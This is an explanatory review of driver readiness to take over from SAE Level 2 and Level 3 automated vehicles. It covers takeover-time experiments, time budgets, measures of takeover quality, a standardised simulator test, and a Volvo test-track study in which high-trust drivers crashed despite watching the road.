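# Driver Readiness to Take Over in SAE Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Vehicles

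## What Level 2 and Level 3 systems require of the driver

Driver readiness is a driver's current ability to take over part or all of the driving safely. It matters in cars that steer and control their own speed but still depend on a person in situations the software cannot handle. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver need not watch the road but must take over when the car signals.

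A Level 3 takeover might begin with a car driving itself in dense motorway traffic while the woman in the driver's seat reads the news on the centre screen. Reading is her non-driving-related task, the usual term for anything a driver does during automated driving other than driving. A crash scene blocks the lane ahead, and the system cannot steer around it. At second 0, a chime sounds and a red symbol lights up. This is the takeover request (called a "request to intervene" in some documents and a "transition demand" in UN rules). At second 1, she stops reading and looks up. By second 3, she has her hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake. At second 4, she brakes, and the automation switches off.

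Her takeover time, from the request to her first deliberate control of the car, is four seconds. She spends the next several seconds checking mirrors, working out which lane is moving and steering around the wreck. If she could have safely waited until ten seconds after the request to act, her time budget was ten seconds. If she had kept reading, the car might have begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. UN rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems normally allow this no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

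Her actions follow the order in *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on human performance in automated driving from ISO, the international standards organisation. The report gives no times for the steps, so the seconds here are only illustrative.

### Who does what at each level

The crash scene is one of the examples in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines its levels by how they divide the dynamic driving task between the driver and the system. This task is all the moment-to-moment work of driving, meaning steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events. It does not include choosing a destination. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so a person can have several roles during one trip.

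| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System |
| Watching for hazards and responding | Driver, with limited help from the system | System |
| The person's role | Driver, supervising throughout | Fallback-ready user |
| Cue for taking over | Anything the driver notices, with or without an alert | A takeover request or an evident vehicle failure |
| Time to respond | None: the driver acts immediately | At least several seconds after a request |

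A Level 2 system detects only some objects and events, and the driver has to respond to the rest. In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull slightly to the left in stop-and-go traffic. No alarm sounds, so the driver has to notice the car leaving its lane and then correct the steering or switch the feature off.

At Level 3 the person becomes a fallback-ready user, someone "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" who is also receptive to takeover requests and to evident vehicle failures. Receptivity is the ability to focus one's attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. SAE International distinguishes it from monitoring by noting that a person can become aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having watched it. A Level 3 user therefore does not have to monitor the road, but must respond to evident vehicle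 failures even without a takeover request. If a front tyre bursts, for example, the user should feel the car pull to one side and intervene. The user is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the automated driving.

Researchers speak of readiness at both Level 2 and Level 3, although strictly speaking the term "fallback-ready" does not apply at Level 2, where the person remains the driver throughout. ISO uses "readiness/availability" for a driver state that predicts how well an intervention will go, and applies the concepts in its report to Levels 1, 2 and 3. A newer ISO specification, from 2025, deals specifically with readiness at Level 2.

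### Noticing a problem and answering a signal

Level 2 and Level 3 systems require different things of the driver during a takeover. In ISO's account, a Level 3 takeover starts with a request from the system. ISO's separate account of Level 2 describes a system that reaches a limit without recognising it, such as a car that follows invalid lane markings through a construction zone. The driver has to see that the car is heading the wrong way, judge that it will not correct itself, and override the steering. ISO calls this a silent failure or a silent limit. The time available depends on how early the driver notices the problem.

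The system limits also tend to differ between the two levels. ISO associates Level 2 with short-term limits, such as those set by sensor range, where the driver must take over at once. Some Level 2 systems stop steering at the same moment they warn the driver. Level 3 centres on limits the system can detect some way ahead, such as an approaching construction site, which leave the driver a time budget for taking over.

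A Level 2 driver needs sustained attention and good judgement about the system's weak points. A Level 3 user needs to be awake and able to notice a takeover request, and then to regain awareness of the traffic quickly. Someone could respond promptly to a chime but fail to notice the car drifting. Takeover time measured from a request is therefore weak evidence of how well a driver supervises a Level 2 system, which may not issue a request at all.

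Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator experiment in which each participant made two automated drives, and the automation failed without warning in both. In the "Level 2" drive, participants had to read roadside message signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the "Level 3" drive, they read the signs and also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. After the failure in the Level 3 drive, they took longer to regain control, left their lane significantly more often, and had more erratic eye movements. Under J3016, however, a Level 3 system should detect its own failures and issue a request to take over. The Level 3 drive therefore let participants look away as a Level 3 user may, but required them to notice the failure themselves, as a Level 2 driver must. The experiment is good evidence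 that looking away makes people worse at detecting failures unprompted, but much weaker evidence about how well they respond to a proper request.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often describe a driver who has lost touch with the traffic as "out of the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle of sensing a state, acting on it and sensing the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, set out to define it for a working group of specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, who found that they did not agree among themselves on what the loop was. Their definitions turn on physical control and monitoring:

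- In the loop: the driver physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation.
- On the loop: the automation has physical control, but the driver still monitors.
- Out of the loop: the driver is not monitoring, whether or not the driver has physical control.

A daydreaming driver in an ordinary car is out of the loop by this definition. Merat and colleagues place these states on a continuum. They do not require constant conscious effort for a driver to be in the loop, since experienced drivers handle familiar roads largely automatically.

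Monitoring, in their sense, requires situation awareness as well as looking at the road. They take the concept from the engineer Mica Endsley, who defined it in 1995 as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. The woman in the traffic jam perceives brake lights, comprehends that her lane is blocked and projects that the van beside her is about to pull across. A driver who perceives only the brake lights may brake correctly and still steer into the van.

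At Level 2 the driver should stay "on the loop", monitoring the road while the system drives. At Level 3, as Merat and colleagues point out, the driver is out of the loop by design, and getting back into it takes longer than reaching for the wheel. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, reviews on-road research in which drivers' visual attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving. In their own study, professional driving assessors tended to take control first and look for the reason afterwards. One described starting the takeover as fast as possible while trying to look again at everything around the car. A driver can take over quickly and still have poor situation awareness at that moment.

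Staying on the loop is hard for a different reason. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long held that people supervise automation poorly, and do worse the more dependable it is. Someone supervising a system that almost never errs spends hours checking and finds nothing. Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues (2017), in *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving*, trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation", one of which is that a more advanced control system can make the human operator's contribution more crucial. The machine takes over the routine work, leaving the rare, difficult moments to a person who has had little to do. Neville Stanton, one of twelve researchers Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed in 2015, considered constant monitoring with occasional intervention one of the major challenges in automated car design,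 because decades of studies have found that people are bad at staying vigilant for long periods.

According to Merat and Louw, people who leave a task to a machine for long periods tend to pay less attention to it, and then become less aware of the system and its surroundings. They also tend to become drowsy and gradually lose skill. Drivers who only supervise also lack the information that steering provides through the hands and body. Drivers can also trust the system more than they should, which researchers call complacency, and then take up other tasks.

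Much of what is known about vigilance in monitoring automation came from aviation and other settings with trained operators. Merat and colleagues wrote in 2018 that automation was often suggested to harm drivers' responses, but that concrete evidence was still lacking. They called for tests in automated vehicles, particularly in real-world conditions. The general weakness in human vigilance is well established, but researchers still need to measure how large it is for a given driver in a given car.

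### A role without a defined state

J3016 names the Level 3 user's role and assigns a duty to it. However, Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3 conditional…*, argue that SAE's terminology neglects the human factors of the transition and does not define what state of fallback readiness is appropriate or how a person reaches it.

The nearest thing to a required driver state in J3016 is that the user be "receptive", but the document sets no limit on how drowsy or how absorbed in a film the user may be. The system must issue its takeover request early enough for the user to respond appropriately. How much warning is enough depends on the user's state, and which states are acceptable depends on how much warning the car gives. Because J3016 specifies neither, a carmaker could meet its wording with an alert user and a short warning or with a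 sleepier user and a long one.

SAE International's J3016 is a taxonomy whose stated purpose is to give engineers, lawyers and regulators a common vocabulary. It imposes no requirements and does not assess whether a feature is safe. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it intends the feature to work, and no set of tests can conclusively verify the assignment. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that "J3016 is a convention" that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent.

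Under J3016, a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat of an engaged Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user, although no longer receptive. "Fallback-ready" names the person's role, just as a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. The term is easily misread as a description of the person's actual condition. Someone else has to specify what that condition must be. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) establishes a procedure for certifying the skills of test drivers, but it concerns professionals seeking a qualification, and a certificate of skill cannot show whether its holder is awake when a takeover request comes.

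Gerber and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from universities, research centres and vehicle manufacturers. The experts wanted the user to stay in the same physical and sensory condition as a regular driver, which leaves cognitive state, arousal and motivation to be managed. They also proposed limiting other activities to the car's own entertainment system, with restrictions or interruptions that depend on the driving context. These are informed opinions about design, and the interviews did not test whether people who follow them take over more safely.

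### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers study takeovers in several kinds of setting, and each has limitations. Naturalistic studies record people on everyday trips without an experimenter in the car, often over long periods and in the drivers' own cars. They show how often drivers of Level 2 systems take over and why. But researchers don't control the driving conditions, and two drivers almost never face the same hazard, so it is hard to tell whether one was readier than the other or just faced an easier situation.

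In a Wizard-of-Oz car, a hidden human drives while the participant believes, or plays along with the idea, that the car is driving itself. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used one in real Dutch traffic jams in November 2024. The participant sat behind a partition in the rear left seat of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a screen showing a live view of the road. An experimenter triggered takeover requests from a concealed keyboard. The participant responded by pressing two buttons on the wheel, but the professional driver in front kept driving. Researchers can use this set-up to study what people look at and think about in real traffic, but not how well they steer.

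The eight assessors in that study received 84 separate takeover requests, a few of which escalated from non-urgent to urgent, and took over another 43 times without a request. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that these experts treated a Level 3 system much like Level 2, scanning the traffic throughout, and that this makes the distinction between the levels less clear. However, the researchers had told participants that their primary task was to monitor the system and had asked them to think aloud about what they observed, so some of the vigilance may have come from the experiment. The researchers also doubt that average drivers, who are more prone to over-trust, would behave the same way.

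Test tracks let researchers stage and repeat hazards with a real moving car, but they lack the variety of public traffic. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) reports a track study in which 40 people experienced automated driving in a rural scenario. A conversational agent built on a large language model checked in with them to counter passive fatigue, the loss of alertness that comes from having too little to do. The researchers used in-car video, sleepiness ratings and interviews, which suit a slow decline in alertness better than timing measures do.

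Most experiments on takeovers use driving simulators, where a researcher can show every participant the same stopped car at the same moment without risking injury. But simulators are less realistic than driving on a road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road work in which drivers responded faster than in simulators, and became faster still with repeated rides, so simulator experiments may overestimate how long an experienced user needs on a real road.

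## Takeover-time experiments: readiness measured in seconds

In a typical takeover experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else. The car then issues a takeover request, and researchers measure how long the participant takes to respond. Engineers need this figure because the range of a car's sensors limits how early it can issue a request. Many researchers also use it to judge how ready the driver was, although timing starts only when the request is issued.

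### A model experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), asked how early a car must alert a driver who has stopped paying attention to the road. They recruited 32 BMW employees, averaging about 28 years old, and put them in the company's high-fidelity simulator, a full car body on a moving base. The researchers told them the automation was flawless and they did not need to monitor it unless it issued a request. The car drove at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. For 30 seconds at a time, participants did the Surrogate Reference Task, a standard visual search task of finding the one circle slightly larger than the others. Half did it on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

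After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the right lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the participants had a time budget of five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had seven, or about 167 and 233 metres at 120 km/h. Participants could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to check to know that. A separate group drove the same road manually and got no warning.

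Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate only when the driver had turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or moved the brake pedal through 10 per cent of its travel, because drivers often nudge the wheel or rest a foot on the brake without intending to steer or brake. Given five seconds to take over, drivers first braked after an average of 2.06 seconds and first steered after 2.27 seconds. Given seven seconds, they first braked after an average of 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65 seconds. They used part of the extra time to decide what to do and the rest to carry it out.

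The drivers with less time responded faster but generally handled the situation worse. They braked more often, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some drivers might have hit a car in their blind spot if there had been one.

Gold and colleagues also measured how violent each manoeuvre was, using the car's peak combined acceleration from braking and swerving. With five seconds to respond, this averaged 6.81 m/s² (about 0.7 g) for distracted drivers taking over from automation and 2.89 m/s² for manual drivers. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78 m/s². Even with the two extra seconds, the distracted drivers were much less smooth than people who had been driving all along. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically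 significant, so the evidence that five seconds is worse than seven comes mainly from the braking, the hard-shoulder swerves and the missed checks.

After exclusions, the analysis covered only 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones, five of which were in the five-second condition. The manual drivers already had their hands on the wheel, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of knowing the traffic from the benefit of being in position. But much of the later work has supported the basic finding that drivers respond sooner and less well when they have less time.

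### Where the clock starts and stops

Gold and colleagues recorded, among other things, when each driver first looked away from the search task, looked at the road, touched the wheel and made a deliberate input. The driver still has more to do after each of these moments to complete the takeover.

| Step | Usual marker | What the driver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes to the road | First look away from the task, or first look at the road | Work out what is happening |
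| Hands to the wheel | Hands touch the wheel | Choose a response |
| First input | Wheel turned 2 degrees or brake pedal pressed 10 per cent | Complete the manoeuvre |
| Stable control | Steering and speed settle, or the driver reports feeling stable | Carry on driving |

The steps can overlap or change order. A driver may grab the wheel while still looking at a tablet, or brake before understanding why.

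Studies measure "takeover time" to different endpoints. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some researchers measure to the first physical sign that the driver is re-engaging, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of the button for manual driving. Others measure to the first conscious steering or braking input. If a driver touches the wheel after 1.5 seconds, presses the button after 2 and brakes after 3, any of these figures could be reported as the takeover time. Liang and colleagues chose the first conscious input, partly because the time people need to get their hands in place varies little between scenarios and the movement may be largely reflex.

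Even researchers who agree on the first input set different thresholds. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the 2-degree and 10-per-cent criterion from 2013 but also required the input to last at least a tenth of a second. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf instead used the angular acceleration of the steering wheel.

When to start timing can also be ambiguous. In an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the takeover request, so a driver who looked up could respond before the request came. A Level 2 experiment may have no request, so researchers start timing when the hazard appears.

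### What makes takeovers slower

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They included experiments at Level 2 and above in which drivers had their hands off the wheel, and measured takeover time from either a takeover request or a critical event on the road. The 520 takeover times, each an average for a group of drivers under particular conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because these are group averages, the range does not show how slow individual drivers were. The longest time comes from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown, so drivers had little reason to hurry.

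To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same study. These comparisons are the best evidence of cause and effect because the rest of the experiment didn't change.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
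| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The difference between a handheld device and a hands-free visual task suggests that much of the delay is physical. A driver holding a phone has to put it down or try to steer with one hand. Zhang and colleagues cite other work of theirs in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request. They found no clear effect of age.

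They then fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the natural logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds:

ln(takeover time) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *a* is a constant, each *x* is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it does not, and each *b* is the size of that condition's effect. For a Level 3 car with an audible request, a driver doing a hands-free visual task, and an urgent hazard, the terms add up to about 0.766. The predicted takeover time is e^0.766, or 2.15 seconds. A handheld device adds 0.231 to the sum, which multiplies the predicted time by about 1.26, to 2.71 seconds. If the situation is not urgent, the predicted time for the hands-free driver rises to 3.43 seconds.

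In the model, using a handheld device adds a little over half a second to takeover time, well below the 1.33 seconds from the paired comparisons. Both estimates show a delay, but its size is less certain. The model also leaves large differences between studies unexplained, which may reflect factors that many papers did not report, such as how loud the warning was or how tired the drivers were.

Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had already practised. Both facts matter when applying the 2.72-second average to a driver whose car issues its first request after months of smooth motorway trips. Liang and colleagues contrast that average with a 1.14-second average for 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues collected from four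 vehicle manufacturers. They take the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can give quite different results. The comparison is loose, since nobody matched the drivers or the hazards.

### How much time to give

A time budget has to cover more than the takeover time, because a driver who first touches the brake at the moment of impact has not avoided anything. Liang and colleagues write the relationship as:

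time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the driver to finish the manoeuvre. It was calculated by taking the time budgets that various experimenters had recommended, which ran from 5 to 15 seconds, and subtracting the takeover times recorded in the same experiments. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. On these figures, the takeover time that most experiments measure is less than a third of the time the driver needs.

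The six-second buffer summarises recommendations from researchers who used different hazards, speeds and standards of success. Some wanted to avoid collisions, while others gave weight to comfort or efficiency. In one of the reviewed experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions below the rate they had set in advance.

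Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows past the takeover time, then peaking and slowly declining. Drivers who get a request very early may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. The curve is a hypothesis based on earlier results, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure its shape. The initial improvement is well supported, but the later decline depends partly on whether comfort and efficiency count as part of the outcome. Some drivers clearly like a long warning; Yin and Pan found that elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

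Because drivers and situations vary so much, Liang and colleagues argue that a car should set the time budget for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a suitable buffer. The car has to make this prediction before it issues the request, using evidence such as where the driver is looking and what their hands are doing. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take longer when they have more time, so the budget the car sets will change the takeover time it has to predict.

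### How well the driver takes over

In its 2020 technical report, ISO treats takeover performance as a combination of time and quality. Quality means how well the driver controls the car just after the first significant input. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, with no agreed standard among them.

A common safety measure is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 30 metres from a wreck and approaching at 15 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The minimum value during the takeover shows how close the car came to a collision, but not how the driver avoided one. Liang and colleagues note Radlmayr and colleagues' objection that a driver can obtain a seemingly safe minimum by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for the occupants and, as Gold and colleagues pointed out, endangers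 anyone following.

Researchers therefore also record the hardest braking and the strongest sideways acceleration. Tyres have limited grip for braking and turning combined, so a car that uses most of it is close to sliding. High values usually mean the driver acted late or overreacted, but hard braking is sometimes the right response to a sudden hazard.

Lane deviation must be interpreted with similar care. It is usually measured as the standard deviation of lateral position, which rises as the car weaves from side to side. Weaving after the obstacle is a sign of poor control, but a large sideways movement during the avoidance manoeuvre may be intentional.

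Some researchers measure how long drivers take to settle after a takeover. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments with drivers who had been playing a puzzle game on a phone. They divided the period after each takeover into short windows and called a measure stable once its value no longer differed significantly from its value in any later window. Drivers' eyes settled on the road after about two seconds. Steering took about eight seconds to stabilise, speed eight to ten, and heart rate more than ten. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had still not stabilised when the analysis ended. The researchers suspect that a driver in this state can manage ordinary driving but might cope badly with a second surprise.

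Those times start from the takeover, so the interval from the request is longer. Gruden and colleagues suggest that the time budget should cover both the response and the settling period, which would make the common budget of about six seconds too short. That standard is demanding, since a driver can avoid an obstacle before the steering has fully settled. Their takeovers also happened at pedestrian crossings, a complicated junction, a school and a parking space, where the situation itself required some of the steering and slowing. They compared each time window only with later ones, within about the first 15 seconds, so the method cannot show whether drivers had returned to their normal standard of driving. When Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, the average times in three experiments were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds.

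How quickly drivers take over often doesn't indicate how well they do it. In work by Zeeb and colleagues that ISO cites, reading the news or watching a video made no difference to how quickly drivers grasped the wheel, but they then steered significantly worse. Measuring only the time to grasp the wheel would have missed this effect.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a peppermint scent could support an audible takeover request after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. Average takeover times for the three versions of the warning ranged from 2.12 to 3.78 seconds, close to the average in the 2019 meta-analysis, yet 16 of the 33 drives ended in a collision with a stationary vehicle. The researchers lost 21 of their 54 planned drives to equipment problems and had takeover times for only 26 of the remaining 33, so the study cannot show which warning works best. It does show that drivers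 can have an ordinary average takeover time and still crash often when the hazard is severe.

### An attempt at a standard test

Experiments use so many different hazards, tasks and measures that when two results differ, researchers often cannot tell whether the drivers behaved differently or only the methods differed. A group of German car manufacturers and suppliers funded a common procedure, which Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) describe in *PADA-AD Test*. The name stands for the four steps the procedure covers (perception, awareness, decision and action) and "automated driving".

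The participant drives a 15-minute simulator course of 12 sections, each two kilometres long. In each section, the car drives itself at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the participant does the same visual search task that Gold and colleagues used. A takeover request then sounds. In eight of the sections, a row of striped beacons appears across the lane 221 metres ahead, which gives a time budget of eight seconds. The beacons and any traffic behind the car appear only when the request sounds, so the participant cannot spot them early.

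The eight obstacle scenarios vary in what the driver has to do:

- change lanes to the left or to the right;
- cross one lane or two;
- steer straight away, or brake first to let a faster car pass from behind.

The other four scenarios need no lane change. Sometimes the road is clear, and sometimes the obstacle or the approaching car is in a lane that doesn't matter. Without these scenarios, participants would soon learn to swerve whenever they heard the tone.

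Schömig and colleagues match their measures to the four steps. They use the time to the first look at the road for perception, the first glance in a mirror for awareness, and the type of response, such as braking or steering, for the decision. For action, they use peak braking and sideways acceleration, the margin to the obstacle, weaving in the ten seconds after the obstacle, and collisions or near-collisions. Drivers also rate how critical each situation felt from 0 to 10.

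In the trials that led to the final design, 20 drivers did the course with a time budget of eight seconds and another 20 with five and a half. Drivers with the shorter budget responded faster and more strongly and had more collisions with the obstacle. They first glanced in a mirror at about the same time as the other group, but braked and steered earlier, before they could have fully assessed the situation. Schömig and colleagues chose eight seconds because they wanted to test decisions based on an understanding of the traffic, and five and a half seconds left too little time for that.

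The same drivers also tried a flashing light in the door mirror that warned of traffic coming from behind. When drivers had eight seconds to take over, the light made takeovers faster in traffic but did not improve their quality. When they had five and a half seconds, it no longer made takeovers faster but still reduced collisions with the traffic behind. Measuring only takeover time would have missed this benefit in the more dangerous condition and made the light seem useful only in the less dangerous one.

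The test has limits as a measure of drivers. Many participants braked first even when they didn't need to slow down, apparently because braking was the simplest way to switch off the automation, so their braking times partly reflected how long they took to find a way to do that. They also received a request roughly once a minute, far more often than drivers would expect on the road. Schömig and colleagues intend the procedure mainly for comparing warning designs during development, not for final approval of a system. They therefore try to put every participant in the same distracted state before each request, so that readiness stays as constant as possible while the warning design varies. The course can also be adapted to study the driver's state, for instance by lengthening the automated drives.

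### From seconds to readiness

Readiness, as ISO defines it, can vary continuously during a drive, and its components include posture, involvement in another task, drowsiness, mind wandering and situation awareness. Takeover time results from this state, but to infer readiness from takeover time, a researcher has to rule out the other things that affect it.

The time budget is the most important of these. In the 2013 experiment, both automated groups did the same search task under the same instructions, so there is no reason to think one was readier when the request came. Yet the group with the seven-second budget took about a second longer to brake. If takeover time measured readiness, that group would count as less ready, even though it made fewer serious mistakes.

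Zhang and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so, following Heikki Summala's work on braking. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. That difference is about as large as the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. A driver who takes over quickly may therefore have been alert, or may only have been alarmed.

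Takeover time is also impractical for assessing readiness in the car, because it can be measured only after the takeover request, and the car has to assess the driver before issuing one. Earlier takeovers by the same person are of limited help, because someone who responded in two seconds this morning may be asleep this afternoon. The assessment has to use something the car can observe beforehand, and researchers have to show that this predicts how the takeover will go.

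Average takeover times can also mislead, because the drivers who crash are seldom the average ones. Takeover times have a long tail, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. If ten drivers have a time budget of seven seconds, and nine respond in two seconds while one takes nine, the mean is 2.7 seconds. That is almost exactly the figure from the meta-analysis, yet one driver in ten has hit the obstacle. If the tenth driver never responds, there is no takeover time to record, so the published mean falls to 2.0 seconds and the result looks better. Zhang and colleagues warn of this effect, since the studies they combined left non-responders out of the averages.

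Average takeover times give some information about slow drivers. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82, so a condition that slows the typical driver usually also widens the spread. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an accident may come from an extreme case, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, which experiments of this size will rarely capture. They conclude that their results cannot support estimates of crash risk or a general rule for a safe time budget. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a system designed around the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

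Takeover experiments provide stronger evidence when they compare conditions. If drivers facing the same hazard with the same time budget take longer to take over when holding a phone, then holding a phone makes them less able to respond quickly. ISO suggests extending this approach to find out how much readiness is enough. Researchers would measure a component of the driver's state, such as drowsiness, before the takeover request and then look for the level at which takeovers succeed in both time and quality. The answer would apply only to that experiment's traffic conditions and system design, and the researchers would first have to decide what counts as success.

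## A test-track study in which attentive drivers still crashed

Level 2 drivers may have to step in without a takeover request, but many Level 2 cars check only that they watch the road or hold the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether this is enough to ensure that drivers step in. They had 76 drivers supervise a car that would not avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one hit the obstacle, although all 21 had looked towards it beforehand.

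### Thirty minutes of faultless driving

Three experiments involved 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automation or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg. Special software steered the car precisely and kept it a constant distance behind a robot-controlled lead car, at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic.

After 30 minutes, the driver could briefly see an object in the lane ahead, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. The lead car then hid the object again before suddenly swerving around it, which left the driver about three seconds, or 60 metres, to steer or brake. The 2018 paper puts the first view of the object 14 seconds before the driver's car reached it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the recordings, puts it at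 about 11 seconds.

In the first experiment, Victor and colleagues described a "self-driving car" in their instructions but asked drivers to supervise it. More than a third of the 30 drivers looked away for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically, so nobody crashed, but only one driver had started steering before the braking began. For the next two experiments, the researchers removed the automatic braking and added countermeasures.

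| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two-page manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |

The manual explained that the driver was responsible for safety and had to supervise the car continuously. In the half-hour classroom session, drivers were also told that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Most drivers took the session between a day and two weeks before the test.

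A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a warning on the instrument display if, for example, the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds in a single glance. Drivers in the hands-on groups also got a message if they let go of the wheel for five seconds, and a sound after ten.

The reminders changed where drivers looked and whether they held the wheel. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the second and third experiments looked at the road ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first. In the hands-on groups, 28 of 30 drivers were holding the wheel as the conflict began. But 30 per cent of drivers in these groups crashed, compared with 23 per cent of those who had the same training and only the eye reminders. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate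 benefit or harm.

Neither the training nor the reminders prevented all the crashes. They may have prevented some, but the experiments cannot show how many, because the only group without them had a car that braked automatically.

The paper's subtitle refers to "eyes on threat and hands on wheel", but most of the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the threat without their hands on the wheel. Only seven of the 21 had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

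### When the drivers looked and when they acted

Pipkorn and colleagues went through the video frame by frame, noting when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally showed surprise, reached for the wheel and steered later than those who didn't. A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. All 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle began steering at least a second before reaching it.

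After the event, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. The average rating was 6.24 among drivers who crashed and 3.84 among those who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues classified 46 drivers as high-trust, 26 as low-trust and four as in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, but the other 25 drivers in that group avoided the obstacle.

| Median time before reaching the obstacle | High trust | Low trust |
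|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Hands to the wheel, if not already there | 1.23 s | 2.40 s |
| Start of steering | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |

The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, that means they started steering about 21 metres from the obstacle, compared with about 37 metres for the other group. Most of the delay therefore came after they had noticed something was wrong.

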